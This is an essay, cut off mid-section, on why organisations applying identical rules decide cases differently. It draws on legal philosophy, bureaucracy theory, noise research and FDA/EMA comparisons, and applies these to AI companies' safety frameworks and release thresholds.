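# Why the same rules produce different outcomes in different organisations, and what this means for AI governance

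## Rules, discretion and the three places where judgment enters

Organisations that work under the same written rule often decide similar cases differently. Researchers have found this among judges, doctors, bank supervisors and drug regulators, and scholars of law, sociology, public administration and economics have argued about the causes for about a century. This matters because societies rely on written rules to keep powerful organisations in check. If a rule leads to opposite decisions in two offices, it protects people less well than they would expect from reading it.

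Drug regulation is an unusually clear example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) each run a programme that gives extra support to developers of promising medicines, and their entry tests have similar wording. The FDA considers whether early clinical evidence points to a "substantial improvement" over available therapies, while the EMA considers whether the medicine may bring a "major therapeutic advantage" or help patients who have no treatment. *Considering Global Development?* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) reviews both agencies' internal files on 151 requests that companies had made to both programmes. The agencies agreed on 93 and disagreed on 58. In 34 of those 58, both had the same data, and the researchers, who worked for the agencies, could find no reason for the disagreement except that the experts had interpreted the data differently.

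The FDA and EMA agree far more often, however, on final marketing approvals. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) cites an earlier study of 107 applications in which the two agencies agreed 91 to 98% of the time. Famous exceptions include Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved and the EMA turned down. Marketing applications normally rest on large trials, while requests for early support rest on small preliminary ones, so disagreement seems to grow as the evidence gets thinner.

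Evidence about what the most capable AI models might do is often thin too, which is one reason people concerned with AI have taken up the old question. In a safety framework, an AI company says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do at given levels of danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. The frameworks have since become more detailed, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they sometimes lack numerical thresholds and do not always make clear who decides. Anyone who relies on a framework relies partly on the judgment of the people who apply it.

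### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes in advance what people must do when stated facts are present. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves part of its content for someone to settle when applying it. The difference is one of degree, and some subjects suit one form better than the other. *From Discretion to Expert Judgement* (Ruiz-Tagle, 2024) recounts remarks by Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, who thought taxation was a good field for fixed rules and town planning a bad one, because every planning decision differs in some respects from the last.

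Discretion is the room a decision-maker has to choose among courses of action, whether the rule grants that room or merely leaves it open. *An Essay on Discretion* (Christie, 1986) quotes an often-cited definition by the American lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis, under which officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose among possible courses of action or inaction. Because the definition refers to effective limits, it includes discretion that no legislature granted, such as that of an inspector whose reports nobody reads.

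The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people used the word "discretion" for quite different situations, and explained the difference with the example of a sergeant. Suppose an officer orders the sergeant to form a team of the five most experienced soldiers. The order contains a standard, but the sergeant needs judgment to apply it, for example to decide whether one year of combat counts for more than six years in barracks. Dworkin called this discretion in a weak sense. If the officer only orders the sergeant to pick five soldiers, the order sets no standard for choosing them, and the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense. Others may still call the selection stupid or malicious, but they can't say that the sergeant misapplied the order.

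Dworkin also used "weak" for discretion to make final decisions. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a baseball umpire who rules on whether a runner reached second base before the ball. The question has a right answer, and the umpire may get it wrong, but no other official can reverse the call. Maurice Rosenberg, another American lawyer, described this as a right to be wrong. His example, which Christie retells, is a 1961 college football game in which the officials mistakenly gave Notre Dame a second try at a field goal after time had run out. Notre Dame scored and won 17–15, and the result stood even though everyone agreed that the officials had made a mistake.

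Christie grants that there is no sharp line between the authority to make uncorrectable mistakes and the authority to do as one likes, but still distinguishes them, because people can call a final decision wrong only if there was a standard for it to breach. Christie then argues that accountability, rather than the presence of standards, makes it sensible to talk of discretion. Someone who answers to nobody for a choice, such as whom to marry, isn't exercising discretion. On that view, the important fact about an organisation's discretion is who can demand an explanation afterwards.

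Ruiz-Tagle objects instead that the usual picture of discretion as free choice misdescribes what officials do. English planning statutes are famously loose, but the courts have read them as imposing a duty to exercise expert judgment, on relevant evidence and within legal limits. In a case about a council's duty to house children in need, Lady Hale described the qualifying criteria as "soft" but held that once a child met them, the council had no discretion to refuse. Ruiz-Tagle is right that vague words do not by themselves give officials strong discretion, but organisations can still reach different conclusions under such a duty. The staff of the FDA and the EMA were all experts with a duty to apply a standard to the evidence, and they still disagreed on 34 drugs.

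### Reading, estimating and weighing

Applying a rule takes judgment in three places: interpreting its words, estimating the facts, and weighing competing aims. Davis placed discretion at the last of these, where an official who already knows the facts and the law decides what is desirable. But someone first has to work out what the law means and what the facts are, and that also takes judgment.

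A simple example shows how each can produce opposite decisions. Imagine two AI companies with the same line in their safety policies: "release only if the risk is acceptable". (Strictly speaking this is a standard, since someone has to decide what "acceptable" amounts to.) Both companies interpret it in the same sensible way. They hold a model back when the probability of harm, *p*, multiplied by the size of the harm, *H*, exceeds the cost of delay, *C*:

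*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

Both companies put the harm at 100. The first puts the loss from delay at 5, so it holds back any model whose probability of harm is above 5%. The second is short of money, or fears that a careless rival will get there first, and puts the loss from delay at 20, so it holds back only models above 20%. If everyone agrees that a model is 10% likely to cause the harm, the expected harm is 10, so the first company holds the model back and the second releases it. Neither has broken the policy or made a mistake about the model.

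The bar depends only on the ratio of *C* to *H*. A company that put delay at 5 and the harm at 25 would also have its bar at 20%. So an outsider who sees only the decisions can't tell whether a company minds delay a lot or minds the harm only a little.

Two companies can also reach different decisions when their weights are equal. Suppose both put the harm at 100 and delay at 20, so both hold back a model if the probability of harm is above 20%. The first company's testers estimate that probability at 10%, so it releases. The second company's testers search for longer, find more ways to make the model misbehave, and estimate 30%, so it holds back. From outside, this looks just like the earlier disagreement. But pooling test results would probably bring these companies' estimates closer together, while it would do nothing to resolve a disagreement over how much delay matters.

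How a rule's words are interpreted can also change the outcome. The cautious company described earlier has a risk limit of 5% and a model at 10%. Suppose 8 of those 10 percentage points would exist anyway, because similar models are already on the market. If "risk" means total risk, the company holds the model back. If it means the risk added by this release, the figure is 2%, and the company releases the model, with the same weights and test results.

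In practice, estimating and weighing are harder to separate. There is no agreed unit for catastrophe, and testers who know the launch date may let it influence their estimates without noticing. Still, researchers can sometimes separate the two. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) does so for physicians who see patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. In its model, each physician forms a belief about the patient from the medical history, a dipstick test and sometimes a microscope, and more skilled physicians get more precise information. What the physician stands to gain or lose by treating is a separate term. Two physicians may therefore treat the same patient differently because one is less skilled with the microscope, or because they care about different consequences.

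The release example has a counterpart in practice. According to the text in *AI Act Documents*, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to specifying their own criteria for accepting risk, and then to deciding whether to proceed based on those criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must fix the criteria beforehand, so that a company can't loosen its tolerance when a launch is near. In Dworkin's terms, the company has something near strong discretion when it sets its criteria and only weak discretion when it applies them. This constrains each company over time but does little to make different companies decide alike. A firm with a threshold of 5% and a firm with a threshold of 20% could each follow its own criteria faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the same case.

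### Leniency, noise and the mix of cases

An observer can learn little from a single split decision, so most research looks at many decisions together. Even then, three different causes can produce similar results. Suppose that in one year a company releases nine of its ten models while a competitor releases five of ten. The first company may be more lenient. Or it may build smaller and safer models, in which case both companies could apply the same standard and the gap would come only from the difference in their models.

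A leniency difference is a steady tendency of one decision-maker or organisation to decide like cases more mildly than another. In the United States, for example, state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks, and the state supervisors are more lenient. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, including variation inside one organisation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to popularise the term, partly through *Noise*, a book he co-wrote. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* cites the book's example of an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, when the actual difference was about 55%. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody can spot noise in a single decision because it is a statistical property of many decisions.

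Kahneman and his co-author Olivier Sibony use "noise" more broadly than this. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony includes differences in raters' average generosity, which he calls "level noise". For comparing organisations, it is better to keep steady leniency separate and reserve "noise" for the scatter that remains, because people can learn to allow for an office's leniency but not for scatter.

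Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, puts the distinction into a small model. A judge approves a claim when

strength of the case > the judge's threshold + error.

The threshold represents leniency, the spread of the error represents inconsistency, which is close to noise, and the spread of case strengths across the docket represents the case mix. Norris applied the model to the Federal Court of Canada, where refugee claimants need the approval of two judges in turn, so the later decision is a check on the earlier one. Judges who approved the same share of claimants still disagreed on 13% of them. Because few claimants succeed, this means that an equally severe colleague would have rejected 58% of the claims that the average judge approved.

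Decision-makers with equal approval rates can still disagree on individual cases. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman gives the example of two judges who each find for plaintiffs half the time. They might agree on every case or on none. In general, if two judges decide shares *a* and *b* of the same cases in one direction, the share on which they disagree is at least the difference between *a* and *b*, and at most *a* + *b* or 2 − *a* − *b*, whichever is smaller. On the US Supreme Court, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time in the 2000–2009 terms and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Those figures alone show only that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases.

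If cases are assigned to judges at random, every judge faces much the same mix over a long run, so a lasting gap in approval rates must come from the judges. Researchers need more evidence to learn how often judges would disagree about particular cases, ideally two independent decisions on the same case.

The drug regulators provide just that, and their 58 split decisions can be sorted fairly well by cause. In seven the companies had sent the agencies different data, and in four the treatments already available differed between the regions, so the agencies were not really judging the same case. Thirteen came from differences in programme policy, mostly the EMA's practice of turning away products too far along in development. The other 34 were differences of interpretation, of which the EMA refused 23 and the FDA 11. This hints that the EMA was stricter, though 34 coin tosses would give a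 split at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. The hint is stronger for cancer drugs, where the EMA refused all seven and the FDA accepted all seven. Outside cancer the count was 16 to 11. Something other than a stricter EMA must explain at least the 11 cases that only the FDA refused. It could be noise or a settled difference of approach to certain kinds of drug, but Hanaizi and colleagues did not examine whether each agency was consistent with itself.

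There are four main explanations for these differences. One is that the rules are too loose and the checks too weak, and that better drafting, training and review can make judgment uniform. Another, from the philosophy of law and language, is that no text can determine how it is applied, however well it is drafted. Scholars of public administration argue that officials' workload and incentives decide how they use whatever discretion they have. Many organisational sociologists hold that each organisation develops its own understanding of a rule as it adopts it, so two organisations with the same text may in practice have different rules.

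## The view that better rules and checks can make judgment uniform

Some official work is already close to uniform. Two tax clerks who receive the same simple return usually calculate the same bill, whatever their temperaments, because detailed rules set the method and a superior can check the sum. Many lawyers, sociologists and economists think other offices could be much more uniform if they had better rules and checks.

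### Weber's case for bureaucracy

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of how an organisation can make its decisions depend less on who takes them. *Classical Sociological Theory and Foundations of American Sociology* (Hurst, 2019) reprints his list of the features of modern administration. Each office has a fixed area of responsibility, and higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials keep written files, train for their work and do it full time. They follow fairly stable general rules that a newcomer can learn. Weber meant the list to describe large private firms as well as the state.

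Training gives officials a common reading of the rules. Files preserve the facts so that someone else can review them, and the hierarchy lets a dissatisfied citizen appeal to a superior. Weber described the result as officials following "calculable rules" and deciding "without regard for persons" (quoted in C. J. Davis, 2022, *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice*). Someone who knows the rules and the facts should be able to predict the decision.

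Weber contrasted deciding without regard for persons with government by favour. In many older states, the ruler acted through trusted companions and court servants with loosely defined powers, and regulated people's affairs by granting individual privileges. A modern agency with authority over a matter has to regulate it through general rules, not a separate command for each case. People without personal connections to those in power presumably gain most from this.

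Officials gain some protection too. Weber observes in an extract in New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* that bureaucracies try to establish regular disciplinary procedures, so that a superior can't dispose of subordinates at will. An official whom a minister can't sack on a whim is freer to refuse a favour to the minister's friend. But superiors still need some hold over their staff for the hierarchy to work. In another extract, in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber argues that elections weaken this hold, because an elected official owes the post to voters or party bosses and so has some independence from the chief.

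### Confining, structuring and checking

Kenneth Culp Davis, the American lawyer whose definition of discretion appeared earlier, was interested in officials who had few rules to follow, such as police officers, prosecutors and parole boards. His book *Discretionary Justice* (1969) asked how to minimise the injustice that comes from discretionary power. Davis believed that officials did reasonably well where rules guided them, and that most injustice occurred where they had little guidance and could act on emotion or favouritism. He was suspicious even of mercy, writing that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate" (quoted in Reiss's 1970 review of the book). Davis wanted governments to abolish discretion that served no purpose and to confine, structure and check the rest.

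Confining discretion means keeping it within set boundaries, mainly by making rules. Davis's model was the US federal tax regulations, which filled more than four thousand double-column pages and had taken thousands of employees decades to write. Structuring discretion means controlling how officials use the discretion they still have, mainly by making them work in the open. For example, a parole board that must give reasons will find it harder to refuse one prisoner parole on grounds it ignored for another. Checking discretion means having a second person review the decision.

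Remington, in a 1969 review of the book, gives an example of a check from Madison, Wisconsin. That April, protesters against welfare cuts double-parked around the State Capitol, and the police chief suspended parking tickets so that officers could concentrate on protecting people and property. He then had to defend the decision before the city council, which debated a motion to make him enforce the law all the time and ended by commending him.

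The same police force soon got into trouble over street parties. Officers allowed a dance on Gilman Street and redirected the traffic. When a mostly student group tried to hold another on West Mifflin Street, the police cited a city ordinance and stopped them from blocking the road, and a three-day riot followed. Officials said that too few officers had been available to stop the first dance. Students found this unconvincing, and they knew that the city had closed streets in richer areas for soap box derbies and block parties. It never became clear whether the inspector on the scene, the chief or the mayor had decided to stop the second dance, or whether anyone had actually made a decision.

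Remington thought Davis's programme offered the most constructive response. The council could have written a narrower ordinance, or at least criteria for enforcing it. The police could have announced a policy on street parties and given their reasons, and the mayor and council could have reviewed it. These steps might not have prevented the riot, since some students wanted disorder, but the students would at least have known the policy and whom to argue with.

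Davis sought the "optimum degree" of control for each power, rather than as many rules as possible. The sociologist Reiss complained that Davis's book gave no way to find this optimum, and no before-and-after evidence that the reforms would reduce injustice. Reiss also pointed out that more detailed rules can give officials more discretion, because they have more provisions to choose among. Remington added that legislatures sometimes write loose rules on purpose. For example, they drafted gambling laws broadly so that professional gamblers could not find loopholes, and expected the police to leave friendly card games alone. When Madison's police chief asked whether to enforce a night-time ban on entering parks literally, council members told him to use "common sense". Tightening such a gambling law would make enforcement more even, but would either open loopholes for professional gamblers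 or lead to the prosecution of people playing friendly card games.

### Scalia's argument for general rules

In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended rules as a restraint on judges. A court whose decisions bind lower courts can decide each case narrowly on its facts, or it can announce a general rule. Scalia recalls admiring the narrow approach as a law student, since it seems to promise better justice when every general rule fits some cases badly. He later came to think that its drawbacks outweighed this advantage.

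One of his reasons was equal treatment. He remarked that children will accept a ban on television, but not one that exempts a brother or sister. A person who loses a case that someone else won wants to see how the two cases differ, and hearing that the court counted nine relevant factors in one and ten in the other is little comfort. People also need to know the law before they act. Nero supposedly posted edicts high on columns, where they were hard to read, and a law whose meaning emerges only in court is similarly hard to know in advance.

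Scalia's other reasons concern the judges themselves. A judge who announces a general rule must follow it in the next case, even if the facts favour a side the judge dislikes. If the judge instead finds a breach only "on balance", the next decision can go the other way, and critics will struggle to prove any inconsistency. Rules can also give judges courage. It is easier to free a hated convict by pointing to earlier cases that plainly forbid excluding a defence lawyer from a police line-up than by telling the public that, on balance, the lawyer's absence may have made the trial unfair.

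The point about critics also affects how well Davis's checks can work, because a reviewer needs a definite standard to compare a decision with. If the test is "all the circumstances", two opposite decisions may both pass review. A reviewer could instead decide every case afresh, and if one reviewer did this for all offices, outcomes might well converge. But if each organisation has its own reviewer, the differences between organisations become differences between reviewers.

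Scalia accepted Aristotle's view that personal judgment should govern where nobody can frame an exact rule. Strauss notes in *With Apologies to Darwin* that Scalia expected balancing tests to be "with us forever" but wanted judges to avoid them where possible. Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, object that the US Constitution uses standards in central provisions, including its grant of executive power. On their reading, a judge faithful to the text can't always replace those standards with rules.

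### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Davis and Scalia both wanted more rules up to a point, but neither had a method for finding that point. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers one from economics. Kaplow argues that rules tend to cost more to write, because lawmakers must settle their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to apply, both for courts and people who must work out what the law will require of them.

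Suppose that a precise rule costs 100 more to write than a standard but saves 2 each time someone applies it. If people apply it *N* times, the rule is cheaper overall when

2 × *N* > 100, or *N* > 50.

The rule saves 1,900 after its extra drafting cost if it is applied 1,000 times, but loses 80 if it is applied only 10 times. *N*, the number of applications, includes everyone who consults the law before acting, so a tax rule may be worth writing even if no court considers it.

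Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. The common objection that rules are crude may come from comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard. Lawmakers could write a rule with as many exceptions as a court would recognise, but they would have to work out those exceptions in advance.

Rules become expensive when cases differ, because each kind of case may need its own rule. For example, an office that makes 60 decisions would be above the break-even point of 50. But if those cases fell into six kinds, with ten of each, and each kind needed its own rule, the rules would cost an extra 600 to write and save only 120. Whether rules save money therefore depends on the number of *similar* decisions. An AI company that releases a few major models a year, each with new abilities, resembles a tax office much less than its volume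 of paperwork might suggest.

A rule is also more worthwhile when inconsistent decisions do more harm. Suppose that inconsistent decisions under the standard cause an average loss of 8 per application, on top of the 2 in extra effort, and that the rule would prevent it. The rule then recovers its cost of 100 after 10 applications instead of 50. If it could prevent a loss of more than 100 in a single case, it would be worth writing even if that case arose only once. But someone has to know enough to write a good rule before the case arises, and for rare and novel cases that knowledge may cost far more than 100 to acquire, or may not exist yet.

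### Procedures for cases that rules cannot settle

When nobody can write a good rule, an organisation can still standardise how its staff reach a judgment. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend this in *Noise* (2021) and call it "decision hygiene". Sibony explains in Inquirer's *Why group discussions often make decisions worse* that the measures are preventive. As with handwashing, the person who takes the precaution doesn't learn which problem it prevented.

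An organisation can begin with a noise audit, in which several people judge the same case separately and someone measures how much their judgments differ. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* lists this audit alongside several remedies, including algorithms. A fixed formula removes the variation because it always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but any bias in the formula affects every decision.

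In an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), Kahneman called independence the deepest principle for human judgments. An agency gets five opinions when five drug reviewers read a file separately, but something closer to one if the most senior reviewer speaks first and the others adjust their views to fit.

The book also proposes a form of structured scoring, and *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* reproduces its steps. A drug agency using it would split the decision into separate questions before looking at an application. These might be the strength of the trial, the severity of the disease, the side effects and the quality of existing treatments. Reviewers would then score each question without letting one score influence another, comparing the drug with similar past cases as far as possible. At the decision meeting, members would discuss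 the scores one at a time and form an overall view only afterwards. This order is meant to stop an early impression of the drug from influencing later judgments.

Averaging is the remedy whose effect is easiest to calculate. Suppose that each reviewer estimates a risk, and that

estimate = true risk + shared bias + individual error.

The individual errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The sum of *n* such errors has variance *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so their average has variance σ²/*n*. The shared bias enters the sum *n* times, so dividing by *n* leaves the same bias in the average.

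Suppose the true risk is 20%, reviewers all tend to put it 8 points too low, and their individual errors around that shared bias are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If *n* reviewers average their estimates, the expected squared error is 8² + 10²/*n*. This is 164 for one reviewer, 89 for four and 65 for a hundred. It never falls below 64, because the average converges on 12% rather than 20% as the panel grows.

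If reviewers' errors are correlated, averaging helps less. With a correlation of ρ between any two reviewers, the variance of the average is σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], so at ρ = 0.5 even a very large panel removes only about half of a single reviewer's variance. Davis claimed that a jury of twelve is better than a jury of one because jurors check each other's weaknesses, and Reiss replied that he knew of no research confirming this. The formula supports Davis to the extent that jurors make different mistakes. Discussion can make their mistakes more alike, which is a good reason to collect their opinions first.

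Averaging reviewers' scores within each organisation won't remove a consistent difference between organisations. One agency's reviewers might tend to rate risks 5 points too low, and another's 5 points too high. With one reviewer each, individual errors will often hide the gap, and sometimes the usually milder agency will look stricter. With 25 reviewers each, the agencies will disagree less overall, but they will be about 10 points apart in case after case. To close that gap, they would need a shared scale, a mixed panel or something else in common.

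Kahneman thought these procedures could also help with a decision that an organisation makes only once. In WBUR's *Cutting through the noise to explore human judgement* (2021), he credits Sibony with the idea that a singular decision is a repeated decision that happens only once. This is convincing for averaging, since a panel's errors tend to cancel even if it never meets again, but less so for structured scoring. An organisation can reuse the same questions for recurring decisions, but for a one-off decision it has to choose new ones and may have few past cases to compare. Similar difficulties make rules unattractive for rare cases, though they are milder for structured scoring.

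### What the view predicts

If this view is right, decisions should vary less as rules become more precise and checks become stronger. Two offices that receive the same cases should disagree less when applying a speed limit than when applying a duty of reasonable care. They should also disagree less if the same superior reviews both. Independent assessments should reduce variation within each office, while shared rules and shared review should also reduce any consistent difference between the two.

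The prediction could fail in several ways. Officials who lose discretion at one stage might regain it at another, for example if prosecutors choose charges based on the fixed sentences they carry. Offices might also keep reaching different decisions despite having the same precise rule and the same reviewer. Researchers who have tested what happens when governments narrow discretion have also had to ask whether the results were better as well as more uniform, since a bad rule can lead every office to make the same mistake. More fundamentally, some philosophers argue that general words always leave borderline cases, so however careful the drafter, someone else must decide whether the rule covers them.

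## The view that no text settles its own application

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly applies to cars, but people may disagree about whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, and rereading it won't help them. Hart meant the example partly as a defence of rules. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that he was answering the American legal realists, who doubted that rules decide much. Hart thought the realists had spent too long on difficult appeals and had overlooked the many cases that nobody disputes.

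### Open texture

Hart gave the full argument in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in a chapter called *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. General words have plain cases, which people classify without disagreement, and borderline cases, which share some features of the plain ones but lack others. An official facing a borderline case must decide whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in the ways that matter. The official can give good reasons for the decision, but Hart insists that it is still a choice.

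More drafting reduces such choices but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as "anything on wheels that carries a person". That settles bicycles and roller skates, but leaves doubt about a wheeled suitcase that a child might ride on. It also bans wheelchairs, which the council surely didn't intend. Hart observes that rules of interpretation have the same weakness, because they too consist of general words.

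The term "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the possibility that even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected happens. This is narrower than vagueness, which a drafter can often foresee. Someone who requires headlights "after dark" already knows that dusk will cause arguments. But another philosopher, J. L. Austin, imagined a bird that met every test for being a goldfinch and then exploded. Nobody would know what to call it, and no drafter could have prepared for it. Hart treated open texture and vagueness as the same thing, and Schauer complains that many law professors have done so since.

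Hart thought open texture had two causes apart from language. One is ignorance of fact, since lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances. The other is indeterminacy of aim. When the council banned cars from the park, it decided that quiet mattered more than driving there. It never considered electric toy cars, so it never decided whether quiet mattered more than the pleasure of the children who ride in them. An official therefore can't settle that question by consulting the council's intention.

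These problems are worse in some fields than in others. A rule against killing works well because very little outweighs a life, and lawmakers can list the main exceptions, such as self-defence. With a duty to charge a "fair rate", only the extremes are obvious, and most disputes fall between them. Hart thought legislatures often did better to let a specialised body write detailed rules for each industry in such fields. This fits Kaplow's point that rules become expensive when cases differ. Hart's view is also compatible with much of the case for better rules, since he believed that determinate rules guide most of legal life.

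### Why aims resist ranking in advance

Ranking its aims may not spare the council from future choices. If it ranks quiet strictly above enjoyment, the faintest hum outweighs any amount of fun, and hardly anyone believes that. The council needs to know how much enjoyment justifies a given amount of noise, and it may not be able to work that out from its past decisions.

Suppose that two councils each ban an activity when

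*w* × noise > enjoyment,

where *w* is the weight the council gives to quiet. One council's weight is 0.5 and the other's is 2, though neither has ever worked this out. A bus scores 50 for noise and 5 for enjoyment, so both councils ban it. Someone humming scores 1 and 5, so both allow it. Then a toy car arrives, with 4 for noise and 5 for enjoyment. The first council gets 2, which is less than 5, and allows the car. The second gets 8 and bans it. The councils had the same rule, the same aims and a perfect record of agreement, but their easy cases had never tested the difference between them.

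A council could state in advance how much weight noise carries, but one number is unlikely to be enough, because the same noise matters more beside a funeral than beside a football match. Only ten considerations, each either present or absent, already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Hart makes a similar point about reasonable care. Drivers normally lose nothing by stopping to look and listen, but they may lose a great deal if they are taking a dying man to hospital. Hart thought people could not settle such compromises beforehand because they make their aims more definite only when they face the case.

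### The regress of interpretations

A more radical argument starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Nothing on a sign-post determines whether a walker should follow its pointed end or its blunt one. Someone could add a second sign to explain the first, but a walker could misread that as well. In another example, a teacher trains a pupil to add 2 repeatedly, with exercises up to 1000. The pupil then continues 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and believes he is going on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because the pupil thinks the new numbers fit them.

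The American philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened this in 1982, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts. Imagine someone who has never dealt with a number as large as 57, and who now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" this person always meant a different function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

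On that reading the answer should be 5, and every sum the person has ever done fits both functions. The person might reply that adding means counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can give "counting" an equally odd meaning. Saying that the person was always disposed to answer 125 doesn't help either, because people have no dispositions about numbers too large for them to handle, and a fact about what someone would say doesn't show what they ought to say.

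Some legal scholars have concluded from this that law is radically indeterminate. Arulanantham discusses three of them, James Boyle, Mark Tushnet and Charles Yablon, in *Breaking the Rules?* (1998). They hold that if nothing fixes the correct use of "plus", nothing fixes the correct use of a statute, so something else, such as a judge's politics, must explain the decision.

This argument doesn't explain why organisations differ, because it applies equally to every rule. Clerks who agree on how to add still disagree about what a duty of reasonable care requires, and an argument that treats both rules alike can't account for that difference. Kripke himself did not accept the sceptic's conclusion, and called the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable".

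Wittgenstein thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. People have learned to follow a sign-post as part of a custom, and they normally do so without interpreting it. An explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one a philosopher could imagine. Brian Bix, in *The Application (and Mis-Application) of Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations to Legal Theory* (1990), points out that Wittgenstein deliberately chose examples on which everyone agrees, and that very few Wittgenstein scholars accept Kripke's reading.

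The regress does show that a text can't guide anyone without training and habits that lie outside it. Several critics of the sceptics reply that legal practice supplies these, as schooling does for arithmetic. Arulanantham objects that they have not shown this. Judges regularly disagree about whether someone has followed a rule, whereas mathematicians don't quarrel over it. The objection is fair for contested appeals but much weaker for speed limits. The extent of shared practice is a factual question, and the answer will vary from one rule to another.

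### Purpose and principle

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought that Hart gave too much weight to a rule's wording, even in easy cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Fuller thought an ordinary car was an easy case only because readers understand the rule's purpose well enough to see that the car must stay out, whether the council wanted quiet or safety.

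Fuller's better example is a law that fines people for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the law applies only to the passenger. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined only the man with the blanket would be unfaithful to the law.

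Schauer replies that Fuller's truck example works only because words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies instead of mounting a truck, nobody would have thought of the rule against vehicles. Hart later conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose to identify its clear cases, but he denied that every system must.

Interpreting a rule by its purpose can make decisions more uniform when everyone sees the same purpose, but otherwise it gives people something new to disagree about. If a silent electric delivery cart arrives at a park that bans vehicles, a keeper who thinks the ban is about noise will let it in, while one who thinks the ban is about safety will keep it out because it might hit a child. The council could write its purpose on the sign, but if it wrote "for quiet and safety", the keepers would have to weigh the two.

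Ronald Dworkin, whose example of the sergeant appeared earlier, thought judges could find an answer even in hard cases. He often cited *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather and then claimed an inheritance under the grandfather's will. Taken literally, the statute on wills gave him the property, but the court refused on the principle that no one should profit from their own wrongdoing. Dworkin argued that such principles are already part of the law. Unlike rules, they have weight and can support opposite decisions, so the judge must look for the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. In his view, a judge needs judgment, as the sergeant does, but is never free to choose at will.

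The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dworkin, Ronald (1931–2013)* (1998) calls the thesis that hard cases have right answers highly controversial. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both Dworkin's conclusion and the distinction between rules and principles that it relied on. *Dworkin on Hart*, course notes from Pomona College, accepts that principles might fill some of the gaps but doubts that they could decide every case in which Hart saw discretion. Tushnet adds that lawyers can always find several principles that fit an earlier decision, so they can apply it in more than one way.

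Even if Dworkin is right, two careful judges may weigh the principles differently, with no agreed way to show which of them is mistaken. Judge Gray dissented in *Riggs* itself. If there is a right answer, at least one of two conflicting decisions must be wrong, which matters to the person who lost, but judges could still reach conflicting decisions.

### Following a rule when it serves its purpose badly

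Schauer replies to the sceptics in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that rules bind people because they hold even where they serve their purpose badly. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to protect its customers from annoyance. The ban covers a guide dog that would annoy nobody, but not a shrieking parrot. If the waiter may admit any dog that seems unlikely to annoy customers, the waiter is applying the standard "no annoyance", and the ban on dogs makes no difference. The ban works as a rule only if the waiter treats "it's a dog" as a reason to refuse, without considering each time whether the dog would annoy anyone.

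This produces some bad results, including the guide dog case. Schauer thinks they can be worth accepting to prevent judges, bureaucrats or police officers from rewriting rules according to what they believe, perhaps mistakenly, to be best. How far to accept such results is a policy choice, and legal systems differ on it.

Organisations differ in how far they let staff depart from a rule's text, and this is a separate reason why the same rule can produce different outcomes. Two railway companies might agree on what the ban on sleeping says, what it is for and what the dozing passenger did. Staff at one company fine the passenger because they are told to apply the words, while staff at the other don't because they are allowed to use their judgement. To reach the same outcome, the companies would need a common policy on when staff may depart from the text, since a better definition of "sleeping"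 would not remove this difference.

### Shared readings

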